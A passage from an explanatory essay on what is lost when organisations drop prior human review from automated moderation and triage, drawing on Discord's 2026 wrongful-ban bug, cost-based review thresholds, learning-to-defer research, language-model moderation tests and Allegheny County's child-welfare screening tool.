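# Removing the human check between classification and action in automated moderation and triage

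## How a classification becomes an action, and where the reviewer stood

Automated moderation and triage is the use of software to sort posts, accounts, benefit claims, patients or suspected crimes so that an organisation can act on them. The software, called a *classifier*, gives each item a label, or a score such as the probability that a post breaks a rule. The *action* is what happens to a person or item because of that label, such as a removal, a ban, a debt notice, a discharge from hospital or a report to the police. In many of these systems, a person used to examine the case before the action took effect and could stop it, which is *prior review*. If an organisation removes that step, the label triggers the action directly, and any human examination happens only afterwards, through an appeal, a complaint or an audit. This is *retrospective review*.

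In 2026 the chat platform Discord accidentally went about two months without reviewing bans before they took effect. Between May and early July, its safety software banned roughly 8,400 accounts over harmless pictures. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* traces the controversy to a user called tallcowyt, who wrote that the system mistook any square grid for malicious content, including chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, adds that this user reported being permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material (CSAM) over a Minecraft screenshot. Discord responded publicly only after about 200 such bans in a single weekend.

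Its explanation came as a thread on X, which the forum user donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, copied out. Set beside each other, the design and the event look like this:

| Step | Intended order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An upload resembles known harmful material | An upload resembles known harmful material |
| 2 | The software pauses the account's uploads | The software bans the account |
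| 3 | Staff review the flagged content | Staff review the flagged content and clear the account |
| 4 | A ban follows only if staff confirm the match | The ban stays, because the same bug blocks its removal |

Discord says the bug hit around 8,200 accounts from May to about the end of June, and about 200 more over the weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, who attributed only the last 200 or so bans to grid-like images and the other 8,000 to "other benign images". Headlines that tied all the bans to grids, such as PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), therefore seem to be wrong.

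Press accounts also disagree about the reviewers. An AI-generated summary, the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), describes the images as "bypassing human review", and LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* also reports that the glitch bypassed the human step. In Discord's own thread, staff reviewed the accounts and cleared them, but the bans stayed in place. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) records the same two faults, a temporary restriction that turned into a ban and a clearance that restored nothing. So review happened, but it came too late and had no effect. If Discord had skipped review, the remedy would be to put reviewers back. On the company's version of events, more reviewers would have changed nothing, because the system failed to apply their decisions to the accounts.

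This is a company's description of its own failure, so it deserves some caution. Windows Central mentions a community note on X disputing the claim that Discord had reinstated everyone. The thread's promise that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken" is also slightly imprecise, since pausing uploads is an action. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes another action taken before review, in which the software automatically removes a matching image and then flags it for staff. Staff must confirm the match before Discord bans the user and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Even when it worked properly, then, the system took small actions before staff checked them, and prior review protected users only from large ones.

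### From upload to appeal

Most automated moderation follows a similar path. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes a simplified version in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), based on discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

Discord's *Our Approach to Delivering a Positive User Experience* describes a service that can check every image upload against databases of known objectionable pictures. It uses *hash matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the fingerprints of files that someone has already judged. Exact matching finds only identical copies, so a person can evade it by cropping or recompressing a picture. Similarity matching also catches near copies. PetaPixel explains the usual method, perceptual hashing, in which the software turns the picture grey, shrinks it to a very low resolution,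 divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on how bright it is compared with its neighbours. Pictures that look alike therefore get similar fingerprints. Discord has not explained why its system matched grids. One possibility is that this process reduces a chessboard to little more than a regular pattern of light and dark, which might be close to something in a database, but that would not explain the 8,000 accounts that posted other pictures.

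Hash matching can only find material that someone has already identified. To find new material, platforms train classifiers on examples that people have labelled. These classifiers usually give a confidence score with each label. Discord uses such a classifier to detect previously unseen CSAM. Dellinger noticed that the company avoided the word "AI" in its explanation of the bans, while most of the angry users used it. The word matters little to the question of human review, because hash matching and classifiers both produce labels that can trigger a ban.

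The pipeline then compares the score with a *threshold* and acts if the score is above it. Many systems have two cut-offs, and a person decides the cases that score between them, a range called the *review band*. Ofcom describes how a sufficiently confident classifier can take an item down within seconds of publication or even before it, while less certain items wait for a moderator. The same company may set very different thresholds for different rules. According to Pinterest's figures for the last quarter of 2022, which Ofcom cites, fully automated tools made 99% of its removals for spam and 3% of its removals for self-harm and harmful behaviour.

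After acting, the platform normally notifies the person. Discord does this through its Warning System (*Our Approach to Content Moderation*, 2024). The person can then usually appeal, and a moderator upholds or reverses the decision. A platform can also restore accounts without an appeal when it discovers a fault of its own, as Discord says it did after the bans.

A pipeline like this makes two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a case it acted on but should have left alone, like the Minecraft screenshot, and a *false negative* is a case it left alone but should have acted on. *Precision* is the share of actions that were correct. If a platform bans 1,000 accounts and 900 of them broke the rule, precision is 90%. The 8,000 bans are, as Windows Central says, a very small number next to Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but calculating precision requires the number of correct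 bans the same system made over those two months, which Discord's thread did not include. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that truly belong to the target class. When real violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false positives.

### Deciding, vetoing and finding out afterwards

A person can stand in three different places along this path.

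In the simplest arrangement, the software flags a case and may recommend an action, but a person decides. Nothing of consequence happens until they do, so the case waits if the reviewer is ill or the queue is long.

Alternatively, the software can announce what it is about to do and then do it unless a person vetoes it in time. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a paper by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts this arrangement at level six on a ten-level scale of automation. Silence counts as consent, so the protection depends on whether anyone reads the case before the time runs out. Suppose a platform holds each ban for an hour, and the one moderator on the night shift can read forty cases in that hour. If sixty come in, twenty bans take effect unread, even though the policy nominally gave all sixty people the same safeguard.

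In the remaining arrangement, the reviewer sees the case only after the action has taken effect, and can then undo it. Discord's bug moved its users from the first arrangement to this one, and then removed the ability to undo the action.

The ten levels run along a single line from full human control to full automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the assumption behind them that more automation must mean less human control. A refinement that Shneiderman reports from Parasuraman and colleagues is more useful for moderation. It separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Discord had automated the first two stages completely, by design. The bug left those stages unchanged but let the software execute actions before a person had chosen them. An organisation can therefore automate heavily and still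 have real prior review, provided that the software cannot carry out a serious action before a person has chosen it. Shneiderman also allows for tasks where no person could step in fast enough, such as releasing an airbag, but asks for extensive testing and monitoring of them. Whether a given kind of moderation is that urgent is debatable.

A reviewer's formal position does not guarantee much, either, because people are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a reviewer approves every flag, the classifier's output in effect determines the action.

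Under the rules Ofcom is bringing in for intimate images shared without consent, the same hash match can lead to immediate removal or to review. The *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* say that a provider sufficiently confident in its hash matching may, for many matches, treat the content as illegal and take it down at once. Otherwise, it should treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the content. In both cases, human moderators should look at "an appropriate proportion" of what the software detects.

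That phrase covers two activities, which Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) distinguishes. In one, moderators look at a picture to decide what should happen to it. In the other, they reassess a sample of detected content to measure how well the technology works, and Ofcom states that this second activity is not meant to settle individual outcomes. An *audit sample* is a version of the second activity in which people re-examine a random selection of completed actions to estimate the error rate. It is a good way to measure precision, but a platform that re-examines 1% of its bans can truthfully say that people review its decisions even though no one has reviewed the other 99%.

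### When a queue becomes a decision

*Triage* is sorting cases by urgency or risk. When a hospital uses a score to choose whom a doctor sees first, the score affects only the order, as long as a doctor sees every patient. If the lowest-scoring patients get a message to stay at home and no clinician opens their files, the hospital has decided their cases by score alone.

Platforms have good reasons to rank items for review, and ranking does not itself close a case. Ofcom points out that in a first-come, first-served queue, a harmful post with millions of viewers would wait behind every older, milder report. Meta has disclosed that it ranks items for review on Facebook and Instagram by factors including how likely they are to break a rule, how fast people are sharing them and how severe the harm might be.

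Limited capacity can remove the human check even when no written rule does. Suppose 2,400 reports arrive each day, the moderators can read 2,000, and the software always serves the highest score first. The 400 lowest-scoring reports wait until the next day, when another 2,400 arrive and most of those outrank them. Before long, nobody reads the lowest-scoring sixth of all reports. The dashboard may list them as pending, but the system now has a cut-off set by the number of staff. Hiring ten moderators or having a busy news week would move it.

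The effect on people depends on what happens to a case while it waits. If a reported post stays visible until someone reads the report, posts in the unread tier stay up permanently, and every real violation among them is a false negative. If the platform hides posts while they wait, it has removed every post in the unread tier without saying so, and the harmless ones are false positives. Delay can have the same effect even when moderators eventually read everything. For example, a post about an election night count is worth little to its author if a moderator restores it days later.

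Whether a system only orders cases or also decides them depends on whether a case can be closed, or become moot, without anyone looking at it. This can't be determined from the software's label, and the answer may change from week to week.

### What moves when prior review goes

Someone has to interpret the ambiguous cases, whether or not a person checks them before the system acts. A reviewer at that stage can look at the picture before the account is banned. Without that reviewer, part of the work falls to the people who choose the threshold and fill the database, who are in effect ruling on pictures they have never seen. The rest falls to whoever reviews an appeal, who decides whether to reverse a ban rather than whether to impose one.

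Moving review to after the action also changes who has to start it. When review comes first, the pipeline sends the case to the reviewer, and a user who is cleared may never learn of it. When it comes afterwards, the user has to notice the action, work out the reason for it, find the way to appeal and make an argument. False negatives are even harder to discover, because the person who benefits from one will not complain. Ofcom therefore wants providers to examine undetected content as well, found through user reports, complaints or sampling. In Discord's case, unusually, the review started automatically as designed, but users still had to raise the alarm because its result never reached them. Discord had a growing number of accounts that its staff had cleared but its software still banned. Routinely comparing the staff's decisions with the bans in force would presumably have exposed the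 bug in May.

Waiting for review can cause harm whether a suspect post stays up or comes down. According to Ofcom, if the post stays up until a moderator sees it, the platform wrongly removes fewer harmless posts, but more people see the harmful ones. If the platform removes posts first, its mistakes harm the people who posted them. Every hour an intimate image stays up harms the person in it, which is a serious reason to act before review. Ofcom's 2026 guidance therefore accepts a lower proportion of human review where the harm is severe, delay is likely and the provider has good grounds to trust its matches.

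Discord's intended pause on uploads was a sensible compromise between these harms. It would have stopped a possibly criminal image from spreading further from that account, and if the match was wrong, the user would have been unable to post pictures only until the review finished. Because of the bug, users lost their whole accounts instead. Ofcom asks providers to consider how promptly they can reverse actions that have a high impact on the user. By Discord's dates, a ban from May could have lasted around two months, and much of that time may have come after a member of staff had cleared the account.

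## Setting the threshold that replaces the reviewer

Without a reviewer, the threshold decides every case. Where to put it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a case really breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the pipeline acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Leaving the case alone costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

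p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the cut-off that a classifier trained only for accuracy implicitly uses, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If wrongly banning someone is nine times as bad as missing a violation, the threshold rises to 0.90. It can also fall below 0.5. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent. The losses need not be financial, and they can differ from case to case. A missed violation presumably does more harm on a post with a million viewers than on one with ten, so a platform could reasonably use a lower threshold for the popular post.

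The formula works with anyone's losses, so someone has to decide whose to count. A wrongful ban mostly hurts the user, a missed violation mostly hurts the people the post targets, and the platform pays for the reviewers. A platform that counted only the subscription it loses might put a wrongful ban at 1 instead of 9. Its threshold would then drop from 0.9 to 0.5, and it would also ban everyone who scores between the two.

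### What the review band was doing

If a reviewer is always right and costs r per case, acting without review is cheaper than asking the reviewer only when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than r, or p is above 1 − r/C_FP. Ignoring the case is cheaper than review only when p × C_FN is less than r, or p is below r/C_FN. Cases with p between these two thresholds belong in the review band.

Suppose a false positive carries a loss of 9, a false negative a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.3. Cases then go to review when their probability of being positive is between 0.30 and about 0.967. If the organisation removes the reviewer, a single threshold at 0.90 replaces that band.

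| Probability of a violation | Cost of ignoring | Cost of acting | Cost of review | Best choice with a reviewer | Best choice without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.20 | 0.30 | Ignore | Ignore |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.30 | Review | Ignore |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Review | Act |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Act | Act |

Cases scored between 0.30 and 0.967 used to go to a person. The pipeline now penalizes those above 0.90 and takes no action on the rest. Out of a hundred cases at 0.93, seven are not violations but are penalized anyway. Out of a hundred cases at 0.60, sixty are violations, and all sixty stay up. The lower range is nine times as wide as the upper one. How many cases fall in each depends on how the scores are distributed, but with the two kinds of error weighted this way, much of the damage from removing the reviewer could be violations that nobody acts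 on.

Removing the reviewer is sometimes right even on this arithmetic, because the band disappears once a review costs more than C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is 0.9 here. Reviews of very disturbing material might cost that much if the organisation counts the distress to its moderators. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the band further.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

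Engineers worked out this arrangement long before social media. Chow (1957), writing about machines that read printed characters, gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting and related the error rate to the share of rejected cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for two classes. If an error has a weight of 1 and a rejection has a weight of 0.2, the machine should decide only when the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The band formulas give the same cut-offs when both mistakes have equal weight.

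*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives cut-offs for decisions with unequal penalties, and lets the penalty for a rejection depend on the case's true class. This suits moderation, where the harm from waiting for a review depends on the post.

A band of middling scores catches only some of the cases a person should see. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguous cases, which fall where the classes overlap, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may well give a novel image a score of 0.99, which puts it outside the band. The usual remedy is a separate filter that measures how unfamiliar a case is, but an organisation without reviewers has nowhere to send the cases this filter catches.

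Later researchers trained the deferral rule itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this field, called *learning to defer*, to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The field extends Chow's rule mainly by accounting for the human's accuracy. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the system's total loss as the software's errors on the cases it keeps plus the person's errors on the cases it hands over. A borderline case is therefore worth handing over only if a person would do better with it.

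*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that platforms generally send a post to human review if its score falls between two fixed cut-offs. The volume of posts partly explains this crude method. In the spring of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each reviewer. Fixed cut-offs don't adjust to the length of the queue, so they send too many posts to review on a busy day and too few on a quiet one. They also treat posts with the same average score alike, even if one type of post is predictable and another is a mixture of harmless and very harmful posts. Lykouris and Weng instead propose sending a post to a reviewer when the expected harm of letting the software decide alone is greater than the delay the post would add for others in the queue. In their model, the average loss from using software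 alone grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view, while under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it probably overstates the benefit of human review.

In this model, reviewers' verdicts also become the labels the classifier learns from. If a platform stops reviewing and does not label a sample in some other way, it loses the data that would show its threshold has gone wrong.

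### Rare violations and the base rate

The cost rule requires the true probability that a flagged post is a violation, which depends heavily on the base rate. For example, a platform might have 10 million posts, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation, a classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent posts, and a reviewer who judges flagged posts correctly 95% of the time.

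| Stage | Violating posts | Innocent posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | |
| Flagged by the software | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 9,025 | about 2,500 | 78% |

Even with a classifier this accurate, five out of six flagged posts are innocent, because innocent posts far outnumber true cases. The reviewer clears about 47,450 of those innocent posts but wrongly clears 475 true cases, on top of the 500 the software missed. The platform also pays for 59,450 reviews, or nearly 1,500 hours of work at forty an hour. The example assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If both tend to misjudge the same posts, the reviewer helps less.

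Removing the reviewer and acting on every flag makes sense only if a missed violation is more than about 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful action. That may be true of a short hold on an intimate image, but it is hard to believe of a ban. To ban without review, the platform would have to raise its threshold. Suppose the classifier then catches only 60% of violations. To reach 90% precision, it could flag no more than about 670 innocent posts, or 1 in 15,000, and it would miss 4,000 violations.

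Test results can hide this problem because many tests use equal numbers of good and bad items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran language models on seven balanced sets of moderation examples. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% of the harmless items and caught about 75% of the harmful ones, so about 93% of its flags were correct. If only 1 item in 1,000 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. The share would probably be higher on a real platform, because test designers wrote some of the harmless items to trigger false alarms.

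The same correction applies to individual scores. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another when nothing else about the population changes. Suppose a classifier gives a post a score of 0.95, and this is the correct probability when half of all posts are violations. The odds are 19 to 1. If only 1 post in 1,000 is a violation, the odds are divided by 999, and the probability falls to about 0.019. For the true probability to reach 0.90 at that base rate, the post would need a score of about 0.9999.

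### When the score is not a probability

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 cases it scores at 0.90 are violations. The cost rule depends on calibration. Suppose only 80% of the cases scored at 0.95 are real violations. With the costs used above, banning costs 1.8 per case on average and ignoring costs 0.8, so the pipeline bans people when it should leave them alone. With a reviewer, a score of 0.95 would have fallen inside the review band and a person would have caught the mistake. The band protects against moderately wrong scores, but not against a case wrongly scored at 0.99. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is also no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

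All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident, but they erred in different directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. These are small models, well behind the best of 2026. Llama's calibration error (0 is perfect) was 0.03 for harmful items and 0.73 for harmless ones, so its confidence was far less reliable on the items where a flag would wrongly accuse someone.

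Hu reduced the overall calibration error 2.8- to 6-fold with temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by the same factor. It doesn't change the order of the cases or any decision made at a cut-off of 0.5, but it can change which people the pipeline bans at a cut-off of 0.90.

A correction made on one dataset may not hold on another. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that companies sell specifically for fast decisions with a probability attached. The scores of one model, Jev, were off by an average of 3 percentage points on one moderation dataset and 18 on another.

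Messoudi and Mansar consider systems that have no person available to take the uncertain cases and so need a default action. In their setting the default is to block, and the aim is to allow as much as possible while keeping the share of harmful items among the allowed ones under a limit. One way to do this is to trust the scores and, if the limit is 5%, allow everything that scores below 0.05. Simple methods of this kind exceeded the limit in about half of the settings they tested.

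A method called Learn Then Test exceeded the limit 7.8% of the time. It tries candidate thresholds in a fixed order on labelled examples and accepts each one only if a threshold that breaks the limit would be unlikely to produce a result at least as good. For example, if a candidate allows 200 items and 7 of them are harmful, the observed rate is 3.5%. But a threshold with a true rate of 5% would produce a result at least that good about one time in five, so the method rejects the candidate. If no threshold passes, the system blocks everything.

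This is a clear improvement, but people still have to label the examples, and the examples have to resemble the cases that arrive later. Messoudi and Mansar treat wrongful blocking as the less serious error, which is reasonable for a question typed into a chatbot. For bans, the same default would punish everyone the software was unsure about, so an organisation should instead use the test to limit the share of innocent people among those it bans.

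### One score, several actions

A platform can usually take several actions, and they need different thresholds. Suppose a violating post does 1 unit of harm, and a warning label prevents 0.4 units when it is right and does 0.2 units of harm when it is wrong. The label is worth applying once the probability of a violation passes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. Using the ban threshold of 0.90 for labels would leave many misleading posts unlabeled. If the platform instead banned people at 0.33, up to two thirds of those banned at probabilities near that threshold would be innocent.

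Adding a milder action also raises the threshold for the severe one. When the only alternative to a ban was doing nothing, banning was the better choice above 0.90. With the label available, banning is better only above about 0.94, because the label already reduces part of the harm at little risk. For a case at 0.60, the average loss is 0.44 with a label, 0.60 with no action and 0.30 with a review. An organisation that cannot afford reviewers can therefore recover some of what it loses without them by adding mild, reversible actions, like the pause on uploads that Discord intended.

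### Who interprets the rules now

When no reviewer interprets the rules case by case, other people interpret them in advance. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described this shift in Dutch public agencies in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*.

The officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department decided that students he had seen arriving by car could pay for themselves. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s the officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. Under a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person saw an application only if the student objected.

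Speeding fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. After that, cameras recorded number plates and a central agency's computer sent out fixed fines. A prosecutor looked at a case only on appeal, and could no longer reduce the fine because a sign had been missing.

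The discretion had moved to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who defined the vague terms and turned the law into decision trees. If they misread a rule, the mistake affects everyone the rule covers. For instance, an administrative court later rejected the designers' reading of the rules on students' travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis do not regard the old system as better, since an official could look out of the window to see who had come by car. They cite research in similar agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when expert systems supported them fully, and that most errors occurred when the support was partial and officials relied on it too much. This is a serious argument against keeping a token reviewer. It applies best to laws with clear conditions, such as a speed limit, and Bovens and Zouridis restrict their account to large agencies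 that process routine cases under a legal framework. Moderation rules about hatred or harassment are much less clear. Bovens and Zouridis also warn that a rigid system can be arbitrary because it ignores facts that ought to matter.

With a trained classifier, discretion is spread more widely than it was in the Dutch agencies. Policy writers draft the rule, labellers apply it to thousands of examples, and engineers choose the threshold. The labellers' part is easy to overlook. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which people agreed only moderately about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. A classifier trained on such labels reproduces whichever interpretation prevailed in them. Using language models as labellers doesn't make the labels neutral. In another study the paper cites, some models consistently labelled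 too little as abusive and others too much.

### Giving a language model the rules

Newer systems can work without labelled examples. A platform gives a language model its written policy and a post, and the model judges whether the post breaks the policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) call this approach *Policy-as-Prompt*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard both work from a policy or list of categories that the user supplies. These systems may still need a threshold. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model produces a probability that the content violates the policy, and the system compares it with a cut-off.

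When a model classifies from written instructions, a platform can change its rule by editing a sentence, without relabelling data or retraining the model. People can also read the instructions, whereas they can't read a classifier's internal weights. But the wording now replaces thousands of labelled examples, and small changes to it can alter decisions. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, tested this on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. They gave GPT-4o mini the same policy in several styles. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. A version with altered punctuation and a concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, yet they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Switching between them would therefore change the outcome for some people while overall accuracy stayed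 almost the same. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording, but a platform would have to test its own prompt to know.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, expect problems such as bias and weak performance outside English to shrink as models improve, but they raise three other objections. The model's developer also gives it instructions, which take priority over the platform's, so the platform's policy is only one of several sets of instructions. Moderators learn about a community by applying its rules, and they lose that knowledge when they stop. A model also cannot take responsibility for a decision, so they conclude that it should only assist people. This inference seems too quick, because a spam filter cannot take responsibility either, and few people want a moderator to read all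 the spam. The company that deploys the system can be responsible for it, if it is clear who chose what.

Tracing a wrong decision to its source is difficult at present. Palla and colleagues point out that the cause may lie in the policy's wording, in the model's interpretation of it or in both, and that policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's supplier all contributed to the decision. They propose recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to go further and publish their decision trees so that citizens could check them. Platforms have a reason to resist, because a published prompt also helps people evade it. Bovens and Zouridis also proposed hardship clauses, which let a person raise circumstances that the rules did not foresee. A platform could offer these without publishing its prompt, but it would need staff with the authority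 to override the model's decision.

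## What reviewers add: context, missing facts and inconsistencies

Besides giving a second opinion on a score, a reviewer can read a post in context, look for facts outside the record, notice that the inputs contradict each other, recognise a new kind of case, see the same odd error recur, and decline to apply a rule where it would defeat its own purpose. Current software can match some of this. For the rest, it lacks either the necessary information or permission to act on it, and a more intelligent model wouldn't change that. Reviewers don't do these things reliably either, partly because of automation bias.

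### Reading a post in context

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, describes one of its first cases in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. An Instagram picture about breast cancer, colored pink to match an awareness campaign popular in Brazil, contained eight captioned photographs of symptoms. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. Meta generally prohibits these but makes an exception for educational and medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post anyway. The words "Breast Cancer" were at the top of the picture in Portuguese, so a moderator who knew the language would have needed only a few seconds to see that the exception applied.

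To match that moderator, the pipeline had to read the text in the picture and connect it to the exception. Meta improved its detection of such signals in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvements helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The improvement therefore relied on having reviewers to decide these cases.

Current models can go further. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models that read both text and pictures on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. With the full policy and detailed rules in the prompt, none of the four main models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities. On another 1,000 posts chosen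 at random, of which the researchers judged 27 to be violations, the results were much less tidy:

| System | Share of violations found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% |

Bluesky's system combines automatic labels with human moderators, and it missed most of the violations. Presumably, moderators never opened many of the posts it missed. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, processed about 49 posts a minute in the test, so part of the models' advantage is that they are fast enough to check every post. But a platform that let Gemini 3.5 act alone would have removed about 33 of the 1,000 posts, about 15 of them wrongly by the researchers' standard. These figures are rough because the sample contained only 27 violations.

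The models did better with more detailed instructions. Adding specific rules and exceptions to a bare list of prohibited categories roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. Some apparent failures to understand context may therefore result from instructions that leave out the exceptions.

The Bluesky labels came from researchers, who were probably more careful than a moderator with a long queue. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used professional reviewers instead. The paper comes from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable videos. On 1,500 videos about drugs, violence or children's topics, the professionals were more accurate on nuanced cases, although Gemini found at least as large a share of the risky videos in two of the three categories. Professional reviewers also supplied the correct answers, which may have favoured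 the humans. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and neither study compares a current model with working moderators on the same posts. I would conclude no more from the two studies than that current models can use most of the context inside a post, but their flags on ordinary traffic are still wrong too often to justify bans without review.

Some of the context isn't in the post. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that insults them by using it among themselves. According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), judging such a use often depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group. Its annotators therefore had to say whether software should report a text as hate speech if the author was a member, and if the author was not. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, confirms that older toxicity classifiers are especially prone to misjudge reclaimed slurs.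 A newer model may recognize the slang, but neither it nor a moderator can determine from the text alone who wrote it. A platform could supply the author's profile and past posts, but the software would then be guessing at users' sexuality or ethnicity, which many of them would reasonably resent.

Asking the author is less intrusive. After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta let people explain in an appeal why they had posted something. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of the users appealing gave an explanation. A third of these users said the post was a joke, and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness. Some of them were surely not telling the truth, so a person or a system still has to assess the explanations. Users can also give them only after Meta has removed the post.

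### Looking outside the record

Some of the most detailed evidence on reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. The score is only advisory, and a person makes every decision. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, defended the tool in an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center site, arguing that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with very imperfect information.

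Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched the screeners at work and interviewed them. Six screeners and three supervisors said that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public systems, and too low if they had little. Screeners also complained that the score gave little weight to what the caller had said. In one case, a caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the screener wanted one because the allegation was serious and an earlier report contained much the same allegation. Another screener disagreed with a high score for a family that the county had just investigated and found to be coping well. The tool had rated the family as high risk again after an anonymous caller repeated the old allegation.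 A summary by the research group GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who disregarded a ten-year-old prison record because it had no bearing on the present.

A language model could now read the notes of a call alongside the family's records, so this weakness comes more from the tool's design than from software in general. Other facts aren't in any record until someone goes to find them. If a report had gaps, or involved a child under four, a supervisor could send a field worker to make a preliminary check on the family. To match this, a pipeline would need to detect that information is missing and hold the case open, and although software can draft the question, the county would still have to employ someone to visit the family.

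### When the inputs contradict each other

In Allegheny County, a technical fault created an accidental test of whether people notice wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros for families that had a history, so the tool calculated their scores from false information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown to screeners.

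One of the tool's two models predicts whether someone will report the child again, and the other predicts whether the child will be placed in care outside the home. The screener sees the higher of the two predictions, or the highest for any child if the report concerns several. A score of 18 or more for placement outside the home triggers a "mandatory" flag, and the screener then needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

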